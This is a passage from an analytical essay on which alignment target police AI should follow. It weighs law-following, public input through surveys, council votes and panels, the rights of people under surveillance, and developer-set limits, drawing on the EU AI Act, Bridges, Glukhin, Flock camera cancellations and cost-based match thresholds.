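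The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Many of the questions that office answers will never reach a court, so a model has no ruling to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues ask, without settling the question, whether Congress could require agencies to use AI that would sometimes reject the president's interpretation. If the model must accept every official opinion, an administration can authorise almost anything with a memo, and the proposal protects people much less than it seems to. But if the model may reject those opinions, software could overrule the attorney general. A legislature could require that a model rely on a legal opinion only after a court or an oversight committee has seen it. This would slow down some urgent operations, but it would prevent officials from authorising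 the model's actions with opinions they keep to themselves.

Deferring to the courts is also risky. If one district judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country, that judge would face enormous pressure, and a mistake would affect every agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country.

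### Unjust laws and lawful harm

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, so they could be fined. A police AI model that followed this law would have identified attendees from their faces.

Kolt and colleagues accept that a well-aligned system must refuse to obey laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about laws that are merely unfair, because a system that picks which laws to follow weakens the principle that law applies equally to everyone. They consider also aligning AI to international human rights law, even where domestic law violates it. This would help somewhat in Hungary, which is bound by EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights, so a model told to follow all applicable law would have good grounds to refuse domestic laws that violate them.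 It would help much less where no higher court can overrule the legislature, because law-following AI would give a repressive government there a tool that reliably enforces its statutes.

Other police methods are legal but still make people trust the police less. The Philadelphia officers who scanned social media for posts against AI data centres may have broken no law, but residents who learn of it may hesitate to post, or to call the police about something else. This is why Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound" that an AI system needs to obey, but that isn't enough on its own. O'Keefe and colleagues also don't want law to be the only constraint. If a police chief forbade such scanning, a law-following model could treat that as an instruction from its principal. But if the chief wants the scanning, following the law gives the model no grounds to object.

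### How specific the law already is

The EU's AI Act shows how much detail a legislature can provide. One of its bans, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't apply to software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries.

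Another ban covers identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other biometric features for law enforcement. It has three exceptions:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

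Even then, a national law must allow the practice, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police can start first, but they must ask for approval within 24 hours and delete the data if approval is refused.

Searching recorded footage for a face is a "high-risk" use, which the EU AI Act regulates instead of banning. Police may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, so limits on an intelligence service's use of such systems would have to come from other sources.

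Much of this would make a good target for a model because it comes down to yes-or-no questions. A model can check whether an offence is on the list and, if the force connects it to the court's records, whether a judge has approved a search. The word "solely" is harder to apply, because a supplier could add one minor fact about each person to a profile and argue that the prediction no longer rests on profiling alone. A model that follows the letter of the law might accept that argument.

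In England and Wales, where the AI Act doesn't apply, the leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the force's live facial recognition cameras in Cardiff twice, on a shopping street before Christmas 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him in August 2020. It held that the interference with his private life lacked a proper legal basis because the rules left "too much discretion" to individual officers over where to put the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist. One watchlist category was people about whom the police wanted intelligence.

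The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on people's data rights and had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. It rejected the argument that the two deployments had been disproportionate. It did not ban the technology, and a force could fix the main fault by writing tighter rules.

*Bridges* illustrates a problem for a model that predicts what courts will do. In early 2020 the only judgment on the question favoured the police, so the model could reasonably have predicted that the cameras were lawful and been proved wrong a few months later. The case gives more support to following the law where the law has gaps. Under the European Convention, police who interfere with someone's privacy need sufficiently clear rules on when they may do so. If there are no such rules, a law-following model has a legal reason to stop, even without a specific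 ban.

### The protest list in two places

Suppose the analyst who wants a list of everyone at a lawful march, ranked by likelihood of offending, works in an American city whose state has no surveillance statute of its own. If he asked the model to demand phone records from Google, it would refuse, because *Chatrie* requires a warrant and nobody has reported a crime on which a judge could base one. As TeachPrivacy notes, the Court also quoted an earlier opinion's statement that short-term monitoring can reveal a person's political associations.

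But the force has already bought its location data, so the model again has to guess about purchases. The cameras and number-plate readers mostly record what anyone on the pavement could have seen, and federal courts have generally let police use such sightings without a warrant. The First Amendment protects the march itself, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that people could not sue over the Army's monitoring of political activity if their only complaint was that its existence discouraged them from speaking out. As a result, courts have rarely ruled on how far police may go. No federal statute forbids the ranking. The model would probably produce the list unless its designers had told it to refuse on modest doubt.

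A short statute can change part of that answer. Since July 2025, Virginia has let police use number-plate readers only for listed purposes, such as investigating a suspected crime or finding a missing person. It has also forbidden them to track people for lawful speech. A model could apply these rules to the analyst's request with very little interpretation.

In the German state of Hesse, the model would refuse nearly all of it. Police there use software that links and analyses their databases. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing this in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for using it. Police may run the most intrusive kinds of analysis only if there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as a person's life, and a peaceful march that has already ended poses no such danger. The AI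 Act separately bans the ranking if it is based only on profiles of the marchers. If it also used their past convictions, it might be classed as high-risk instead of banned, but the analyst would still need a lawful way to get the names.

The two answers differ mostly because the two legal systems treat gaps in the law differently. In Hesse the police may combine the data only if a law specifically gives them that power, while in the American city the analyst mainly needs there to be no law against it.

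## The case for following the public

In an American city with no surveillance law of its own, a model that follows the law has to decide questions no legislator has considered. One answer is to ask the public. Police owe their powers to the public and rely on residents to report crimes and give evidence. British officials call this policing by consent. The consent is collective, so police can arrest someone who objects. For this consent to mean much, the public needs some say in how police use their powers, including what their software looks for.

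National statutes reflect some of that consent, but they are slow and general, and few would settle whether face-scanning cameras belong outside a particular mosque. Officials can find out more by surveying people, letting elected local bodies vote, or giving a selected panel time to hear and discuss evidence.

### What people tell surveys

Most people in Britain support police use of AI when asked about it in general terms. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), a random-sample survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales, found 64 per cent in favour and 11 per cent against. CENTRIC's *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people across the UK about police AI as a whole, found 61.3 per cent in favour and 19.1 per cent against.

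Public support varies widely by use. CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University, asked people about 32 possible uses. Acceptance ranged from 62.4 per cent for identifying people who sexually exploit children to 27.4 per cent for having AI answer emergency calls. In the Home Office survey, 81 per cent accepted live facial recognition at airports but only 37 per cent accepted it on residential streets. These figures are more useful than overall support for setting an alignment target, because a system has to distinguish one search from another.

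People also attach conditions to police use of AI. Three-quarters of CENTRIC's respondents wanted a mandatory accountability process before police deploy AI, and fewer than a fifth thought there was enough accountability already. Of the five safeguards CENTRIC asked about, close monitoring and accountability reassured them most, and explaining and justifying a system reassured them least. The public rationale that Gabriel asks of anyone deploying such a system would therefore leave many people unconvinced.

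Percentages don't show how people reconcile safety with privacy. To find out, Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson (2023), in *Safety, Privacy, or Both*, asked 43 people in the UK, the Netherlands and Germany to sort nine strongly worded statements by how much they agreed with them. Each position on the scale had a limited number of places, so participants had to decide which statements mattered most to them, and they explained their choices in interviews. A statistical analysis then grouped people who had sorted the statements in similar ways, which produced five viewpoints:

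- "Privacy First" participants thought it fine to falsify their personal information online, even if this made police systems less accurate.
- "Safety First" participants accepted police monitoring of what they did online and put other people's safety above their own privacy.
- "Protective AI" participants liked the idea of AI discouraging aggression in crowds, but still wanted control over their personal information.
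- "Not Me" participants wanted the security that police AI might bring, preferably without the police using their own data.
- "Anti-surveillance" participants were the only ones who approved of destroying facial recognition cameras in places where they might lead to biased over-policing.

Four of the five groups, including the Anti-surveillance one, agreed that they had a moral responsibility to put other people's safety before avoiding police AI. So supporters and opponents of surveillance have more in common than a yes-or-no question would suggest. The study can't show how common each viewpoint is, because no participant was over 60, the German participants were mostly young women, the Dutch ones had cybersecurity expertise and the British ones had a migration background.

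### Votes before police buy

American police departments have often acquired surveillance tools without a public vote, sometimes with grants that never went through the council's budget. In 2016 Santa Clara County, California, passed an ordinance to stop this, and more than 20 other cities and counties have since adopted similar ones, many based on a model bill from the American Civil Liberties Union.

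Under a typical ordinance, the police must publish a description of the tool, its likely effects on civil liberties and a policy on who may use it, for what, and how long they will keep the data. The council then holds a public hearing and votes. If it approves, the police report each year on how they have used the tool, and they need another vote before using it for a new purpose. This last rule matters because a supplier can add features with a software update. For example, an update could let the police search for people by their movements using number-plate cameras that the council approved only for finding stolen cars.

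This kind of review can find problems that no survey respondent would know to mention. In advice published by the City of Berkeley (2026), the city's police oversight board pointed out that Berkeley's contract with Flock Safety, which makes number-plate cameras, let the company keep anonymised data derived from the city's records forever. Any company that bought Flock would also get Berkeley's data without the city's consent.

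Elsewhere a council may lack the power to decide. In August 2026 the council in Binghamton, New York, passed a resolution urging the mayor to end the city's contracts for Flock cameras. The contracts and the city's administrative structure leave that decision to the mayor, according to Pipe Dream's *Binghamton City Council urges Kraham to terminate Flock Safety contract* (2026). He defended the cameras, saying they had helped in hundreds of investigations.

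### Why cities dropped Flock

Flock has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The cameras record each passing car's plate, appearance, location and time, and police can search the records later. Secure Justice, a group that campaigns against surveillance, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 90 of them dropped it in August 2026.

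Some cities had lost control of who could see their data. Police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on a setting that let federal agencies search the city's records, in violation of state law, according to Berkeley's oversight board. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that the council voted unanimously in February to end the contract. *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes fears among residents of other cities that local records were helping federal agents deport people. Concerns about immigration enforcement also contributed to a September vote in Albany, California, where the council turned down a replacement contract with another supplier, Motorola, that would have meant fewer cameras (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*).

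Other places acted after officers apparently used the cameras for personal reasons. San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November to end its contract. Several members changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer may have tracked a domestic violence victim, according to a news report that PANA, a local advocacy group, shared in *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). In Reynoldsburg, Ohio, an internal investigation found that an officer had used the technology more than 40 times to track a former partner.

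Los Angeles police decided in July not to renew their contract with Flock because they objected to the company owning the data. An audit had also found that in two months they investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The opposition crossed party lines. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said people's driving was none of the government's business, and days later the state barred number-plate readers from its highways.

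On 3 November, League City, a suburb of Houston, asked voters whether to keep its Flock cameras. In unofficial results, 25,436 voted against keeping them and 21,673 voted for (Percival, 2026, *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras*). The mayor had told the council that the cameras "definitely work" but had also raised privacy concerns. A police evaluation would only measure whether the cameras solve crimes, while public control also lets voters decide whether solving them is worth recording everyone's journeys.

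The public does not always choose less surveillance, and some cities object to Flock's terms more than to the technology. Dunwoody, Georgia, kept its cameras. Denver switched to another supplier, Axon, and set new rules on how long the police can keep data and when they can share it with federal authorities. Denver's decision is more useful for choosing an alignment target than a cancellation, because it specifies what the system may do. The backlash has also affected cities that kept Flock. In August the company made misuse detection mandatory for all customers and cut the default retention period in some places from 30 days to a week.

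### Letting the public write a model's rules

Councillors have limited time and many other things to vote on. A deliberative panel gives a few dozen residents, usually chosen to resemble the population, several sessions to question experts and agree on recommendations. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, convened 50 people as a Citizens' Biometrics Council. Its members asked for new legislation, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for biometric technology. A Civic Assembly in Cambridge, Massachusetts, was due to review the city's gunshot detectors and park cameras on 7 November 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026).

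These panels advise governments, but the public can also help write the rules that a developer trains into a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Software identified two groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers kept statements that had broad support in both. They turned these into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

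The two documents overlapped by about half. The public's document put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as race and disability, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Public input therefore made a modest difference to the model's behaviour.

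The statements the researchers left out matter more for police. One proposal was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither made it into the constitution, because the two groups disagreed. The protest list raises the same dispute, so a model trained on the agreed rules would get little help from them. Participants were also thinking about a general chatbot. A panel writing rules for a police model could consider particular searches, and people might agree on those more easily than on liberty in general.

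### Low information and shifting answers

Many people have opinions about police technology without knowing much about it. Only a quarter of the Home Office's respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police facial recognition, and 11 per cent had never heard of it. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a 2025 survey run with the civil liberties group Liberty, found that many people did not know how little regulation there was.

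People's answers also depend on the question. In the Home Office survey, 306 people said it was never acceptable for police to use live facial recognition to find suspects. When then asked about particular offences, 54 per cent of these people accepted it for murder, and only 30 per cent still rejected it for every offence. In a January 2026 survey by University of Reading researchers, almost 80 per cent were comfortable with police using the technology to look for people on watchlists, but only about 55 per cent trusted them to use it responsibly. A newspaper could report either figure as the public's view. An Opinium poll that asked about fears found that more than three in five Britons worried about the technology wrongly implicating them (McDonald, 2026, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*).

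An agency could take advantage of this. The Home Office found that 64 per cent of respondents accepted live facial recognition at protests, and a police chief might cite that figure to justify the protest list. But the Home Office had described cameras that look for people on a watchlist, and did not ask whether police should record the name of everyone who came.

Defenders of public control can reply that voters know little about most of what governments do, yet nobody concludes that officials should set their own limits. Hearings and panels also exist partly to inform people. The city council in Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8–0 to stop using Flock cameras after weeks of study and public comment (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*).

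Surveys can still help if officials use them to compare cases. The CENTRIC and Home Office surveys asked different questions, but in both, people were most willing to accept AI against the most serious crimes, such as terrorism. That ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage. This approach does not work for secret programmes. For an intelligence service, the public can at most decide in advance which kinds of data and searches to allow, and rely on inspectors to check that the service complies.

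### When a majority approves surveillance of a minority

Better information doesn't help people who are outvoted. In the Home Office survey, 79 per cent thought live facial recognition was always or usually acceptable in high-crime areas, but only 36 per cent thought so in low-crime areas. Many people who approve of the cameras may therefore seldom walk past one. White respondents were more likely than others to support police facial recognition, and Black respondents were more likely to oppose it. Ethnic minority respondents were also more likely to say they would avoid places where police were using live facial recognition.

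A majority may even expect the burden to be unequal and approve anyway. Pew Research Center's *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good* (2022) found that most Americans expected police to use the technology to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, but more still thought its widespread use would be good for society than bad. The "Not Me" participants in the study by Ezzeddine and colleagues were open about wanting security at the expense of other people's privacy.

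The Flock cancellations are weak evidence against this objection. Number-plate cameras record every driver, so most voters had their own privacy to protect. They have no such reason to oppose face-scanning cameras on one housing estate, or software that scores a few hundred young men for their risk of violence.

One reply is that minorities disagree among themselves, and people in heavily policed areas are often victims of crime too. Among respondents who did not trust the police at all, 30 per cent supported facial recognition and 39 per cent opposed it. Anyone who rejects the technology on their behalf overrules some of them. Police chiefs and software engineers are not obviously better placed than voters to speak for them.

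A city could also count support differently, by giving people from heavily policed areas extra places on a panel or by requiring a majority in the affected neighbourhood as well as in the whole city. The chatbot experiment similarly required agreement from both groups, although its software grouped people by how they voted, not by who would bear the consequences. Such rules would let a small group block cameras that most of its neighbours want, and officials would still have to decide which groups count. A neighbourhood vote would do little for undocumented immigrants, who can't vote, or for a religious minority scattered across the city, so most defenders of public control also accept some rights that no majority can override.

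## The case for protecting the people surveilled

If some rights hold even against a majority, they could also limit what police software does on anyone's behalf. Hardly anyone defends the stronger claim that the software should serve the people it watches as a lawyer serves a client. A camera system that served everyone in view would warn a burglar that officers were coming and hide from police that it had recognized a man wanted for rape. It would also have to choose between people whose interests conflict, such as a pickpocket and his victim.

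The more modest claim is that the system should keep working for the police but respect the rights of the people it watches. A burglar, like anyone else, has a right to a fair trial, but he has no right to get away with burglary. The marchers' right to protest peacefully is a better reason to refuse the protest list than their interest in going unwatched, which burglars share.

### Rights as limits

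The American philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. The alternative is to try to minimise the total violations of rights. A police chief could use that approach to defend the protest list, because assaults violate rights too, and naming 5,000 marchers might prevent enough assaults to lower the total. Nozick would reject this defence because each marcher's right limits what the police may do to that marcher, even when violating it would help someone else.

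Legal rights are usually more flexible. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, but a state may interfere with it if the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". A well-founded search can therefore override a burglar's privacy. The state must still justify what it did to that particular person, and a general fall in crime may not be enough.

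### Justifying a rule to the person who loses most

Contractualism, a moral theory, offers a way to work out where such limits should be. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) summarises the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an action is permissible if people can justify it to one another by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects on their own behalf, but in terms of how the principle would affect anyone in their position. "I would be less likely to be robbed" is therefore a valid reason, but "our clear-up rate would improve" is not.

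*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies the same test to the goals and standards of AI systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a contractualist approach prevents one party from imposing its view on the others, which is an obvious danger when one party is a police force. But police can't negotiate with everyone who will walk past a camera, so somebody has to work out what those people could accept. If the force's own staff do this, they may well overestimate how much the public would accept.

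Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so it matters whose is strongest. Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people affected by violence in London, has a strong one. In February 2024 a live facial recognition system near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). He told reporters they kept him for half an hour.

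Most Londoners face a tiny risk of a false match, so the police might easily justify the cameras to each of them in advance. Contractualists disagree about whether that is enough, or whether a rule must also be justifiable to the person who ends up worse off under it. Thompson has a serious objection on either view, because his risk was above average from the start and will stay high as long as his brother is on the list.

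Other people would object if the police gave up the cameras. If the cameras let officers catch a man before he stabs someone, the intended victim would have a stronger objection to a ban than Thompson has to a half-hour stop. If the cameras only saved each of a thousand shops a few pounds, Thompson's objection would be stronger, because Scanlon does not let the shopkeepers add their small losses together.

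Contractualists' refusal to add up losses across people can also weaken the case for privacy. Mass surveillance may take only a little from each of several million people, and none of them loses as much as a murder victim does. Anyone who opposes it on contractualist grounds needs to show that it does more to each person than record their face. It might, for example, make people afraid to protest, which would leave everyone with a less free country.

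Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the London force's policy on the cameras, arguing that it left officers too much discretion. The High Court rejected the claim in April 2026. The policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security (such as at major events), and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will turn up. Before each deployment, officers must consider whether it would deter lawful protest. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether its benefits justified its effects on people like him, which is the question a contractualist would want answered.

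### *Glukhin v Russia*

The rights of the people surveilled matter most where national law lets the police watch them. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned Nikolay Glukhin, who rode the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of Glukhin on Telegram, a messaging service, and identified him in less than two days, although the pictures did not include his name.

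Police arrested Glukhin at an underground station a week after the protest. He said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, because the cardboard figure counted as a "quickly (de)assembled object" and he had not notified the authorities before demonstrating with it.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges inferred it from how quickly the police had found him, from the lack of any other explanation, and from the government's failure to deny it. They held unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to free expression and private life.

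The judges accepted that the police had a legal basis in Russian law, but strongly doubted that the law was clear enough, because it set no limits on when police could use facial recognition or on whom. They also assumed that the police were trying to prevent crime. The case therefore depended on whether the surveillance was necessary. Facial recognition was highly intrusive, and the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions, so the government needed a very good reason to use it. Its only reason was a minor offence in which nobody had blocked traffic, damaged property or been violent. The judges also thought that using the technology on peaceful protesters could deter other people from speaking out.

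A model that followed only Russian statutes would probably have helped police find Glukhin. A model that followed all applicable law would have had grounds to refuse under the Convention, as with Hungary's Pride law, but Russia stopped being a party in September 2022. A developer who wanted the same limit in Russia now would have to build it in without a court to enforce it, and would need to explain why Russian police should accept it.

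The ruling leaves a lot of room for police technology. The judges said that the fight against crime depends to a great extent on modern methods of identification, and they ruled only on the use of facial recognition against Glukhin. His case was easy, since he was alone and peaceful. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights went further in a 2020 report, which the judgment quotes. She recommended that states never use facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters and that they use existing footage only to identify people suspected of serious crimes, which would rule out the protest list.

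### Whose losses a threshold counts

When a search is permissible, someone still has to decide how high the system's confidence in a match must be before the police act on it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard method, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost.

Let p be the probability that the person on camera is the one the police want. Let F be the cost of a false positive, such as stopping an innocent person, and let M be the cost of a miss, meaning that the wanted person walks past. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the police act, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If they do nothing, the expected cost is pM. Acting is better when:

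(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the police should act when:

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose one force thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless stop, so F = 1 and M = 9, and its threshold is 0.10. Another force thinks a needless stop is nine times as bad as a miss, so F = 9 and M = 1, and its threshold is 0.90. Both use the same software. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance that a passer-by is the wanted man, the first force stops him and the second does not.

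The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. Doubling the weight given to both leaves it unchanged, so a police chief who says that both errors are terrible has given no guidance on where to set it. The calculation also works in reverse. A force that stops people at a threshold of 0.10 is treating one missed suspect as equal to nine needless stops, whether or not anyone there has said so.

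Real thresholds are harder to interpret. London and South Wales police use 0.64, while Essex police use 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. These numbers measure how similar two faces are, so a score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the match is right. That chance also depends on who is walking past. Suppose that on one street, one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist and matches at a certain score are right half the time. On a second street, where only one in 10,000 is on the list and the crowd is otherwise similar, matches at the same score would be right about 9 per cent of the time. The force with a threshold of 0.10 should act on the match in the first street and ignore it in the second.

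When British police chiefs briefly raised the threshold for retrospective facial recognition searches, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent, Wilding and Boffey report. Police documents described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The forces noticed the missing leads immediately, but people whose faces wrongly appear in search results seldom find out, so they were in no position to lobby for keeping the higher threshold.

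The police can reasonably reply that F is small in these searches. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator must look for other evidence before acting, according to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025). If those checks work, appearing in a list of results harms an innocent person much less than being stopped in the street. A force should therefore set different thresholds for different uses, such as a lower one for an abducted child than for a stolen bicycle.

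The formula has two limits that matter for rights. First, it treats correct matches as harmless, but Glukhin was harmed because the Moscow police identified him correctly. More accurate software would have made his position worse. The decision about whether a search is permissible therefore has to come before any threshold is set. Second, F is usually an average, which hides the harm to people like Thompson, who may face the same mistake repeatedly. A contractualist would set F according to the harm the system does to them.

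### Evidence, notice and a way to object

Respecting suspects' rights includes reporting evidence in their favour, as well as refusing some searches. Suppose a detective asks a language model for everything that links a man to a burglary, and a number-plate reader recorded his car 60 miles away at the time. A literal answer could omit that record, but a model that respected the man's rights would report it prominently, along with any other faces that matched the burglar's almost as well as his. American prosecutors already have a duty to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and English investigators must pursue reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect. Both duties depend on someone noticing the evidence, and software can search far more records than a detective can. Reporting it also helps the police, because the burglar stays free while they pursue the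 wrong man.

A person also needs to know that a system has flagged them. Glukhin had to persuade a court in Strasbourg that the police had used facial recognition at all, when a log entry would have shown this. The system should record each flag, the reason for it and what officers did next, and the force should tell the person they were flagged. Notifying everyone a camera scans would be self-defeating, because the police would first have to identify them all. A sign in the street is enough for passers-by whose data the system deletes at once, as London's system does when it finds no match.

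Once people know, they need a way to object. The European Commission's *Article 86* describes a right under the EU's AI Act to a clear explanation when a high-risk system's decision significantly affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc lists biometrics and law enforcement among the areas this right covers, but EU or national law can make exceptions. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules has become law, so those for law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027.

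Somebody outside the investigation needs the power to delete a record or remove a name from a watchlist, because an explanation alone doesn't correct anything. The British government plans an independent body that could enforce standards for police facial recognition, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). Even such a body might not fully help Thompson, because the obvious way to stop the cameras from confusing him with his brother is to keep a scan of his own face on file, and he might reasonably refuse.

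### Covert investigations

Immediate notice would ruin many investigations. If a gang learned that the police were tracking its cars, it would use different ones. The usual answer is to delay notice until it can do no harm. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights heard complaints from five people, including the chair of the Warsaw Bar, who suspected that Polish agencies were watching them and had no way to find out. The court unanimously found three violations of the right to private life. Among other faults, Polish law never required agencies to inform a target, even once doing so would no longer endanger the operation, and it let courts authorise surveillance without confirming that there was a reasonable suspicion against the target.

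Police software could make delayed notice the default. Whenever it flagged someone, it would set a date for telling them, and an officer who wanted more time would have to persuade a judge. The drawbacks are that each notice would reveal a little about police methods and could frighten the person who gets it. A marcher who gets a letter saying the police identified her might skip the next march, although she could at least complain about being identified.

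Some operations never become safe to disclose, because notice might expose an informant or because an intelligence service might watch the same foreign agents for decades. In these cases, an independent inspector has to check the surveillance on the target's behalf. The European Court of Human Rights also suggested letting people who fear they have been watched ask for a review without first proving it. An inspector is a weaker safeguard than notice, because the target can't supply facts that only he knows, such as having a brother who looks like him.

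### The rights of victims

A system that protected only suspects would neglect victims of crime, who also have rights. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held that London's police had violated the rights of two women by failing to investigate the serial rapist John Worboys properly. Britain set up the database behind its retrospective face searches after a man murdered two schoolgirls in Soham in 2002. The Home Office says that if the right person is in the database, a search will return the match more than 99 per cent of the time. A rape victim could reasonably reject a rule that banned all such searches.

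This objection defeats the view that police AI should serve whoever it watches. It does much less damage to the view that rights should limit the system, because victims' rights can be weighed alongside those of the people watched. Victims' claims are strongest when the police are investigating a particular crime or trying to prevent a specific danger. They are weaker when the police want records in case they turn out to be useful, since nobody can say which victim the records would help. Victims also have reason to want limits on surveillance, because police can misuse it, as the Ohio officer did when he used number-plate cameras to track a former partner.

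The comparison may not settle the many cases in between. For example, a burglary victim's claim to a face search and an innocent lookalike's claim to protection from a careless one are both real, and reasonable people will weigh them differently.

The protest list is an easier case, even when there is a victim. Suppose someone at the march threw a brick that blinded a shopkeeper. A model limited by the marchers' rights could search footage from outside the shop for the person who threw the brick, report any evidence that pointed to someone else, and discard the other faces. It would still refuse to name everyone who came or to rank them by likelihood of offending, because the shopkeeper's injury gives the police no reason to suspect the rest of the crowd.

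## The case for limits set by the developer

If the company that built a model forbids it from naming everyone at a march, that rule could protect the marchers even where no court or parliament has adopted one. Developers already write such rules into their usage policies, government contracts and model specifications. They argue that they know what their models do badly and can act before courts or parliaments do.

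### Knowledge and speed

A developer tests its model before release and often sees how it fails for thousands of customers afterwards, while a police force sees only its own results. If a model invents a detail in one report out of 500, a small force might not notice for years, and by then prosecutors may have charged somebody because of it. Amodei relied on a developer's knowledge of how its model fails when he refused to let the Department of War use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI warns in its July 2026 principles for national security work that the people meant to catch such errors may defer to the model or lack the time to check it. An officer's signature therefore doesn't guarantee that an officer made the decision.

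Unreliability is a good reason to keep a model away from arrests, but a weak reason to refuse the protest list, because an accurate list would harm the marchers more. It will become a weaker reason as models improve. Amodei objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had not anticipated it, and a developer can set limits faster than lawmakers can. The EU's high-risk rules for police AI don't start until December 2027, and Congress has not decided whether agencies need a warrant to buy location data. A company can change its terms in a day, and the change can apply to every police force that uses its models, including forces in countries with no surveillance law.

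Companies can loosen their terms just as fast, as OpenAI and Google did without having to hold a hearing. OpenAI once prohibited the use of its technology for warfare, then deleted the ban without announcing it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms.

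### Four documents compared

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who uses Claude, including through another company's product. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract the two sides agreed to on 27 February and the language they had added by 2 March. OpenAI's July principles set out which national security and police work the company will support, and *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) confirms that they also apply to the existing contract.

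The fourth document is the Model Spec, OpenAI's account of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) opens with "red-line principles" for all OpenAI deployments. OpenAI most recently revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared that revision with an earlier version and found the red lines unchanged.

| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's contract | OpenAI's July principles | OpenAI's Model Spec |
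|---|---|---|---|---|
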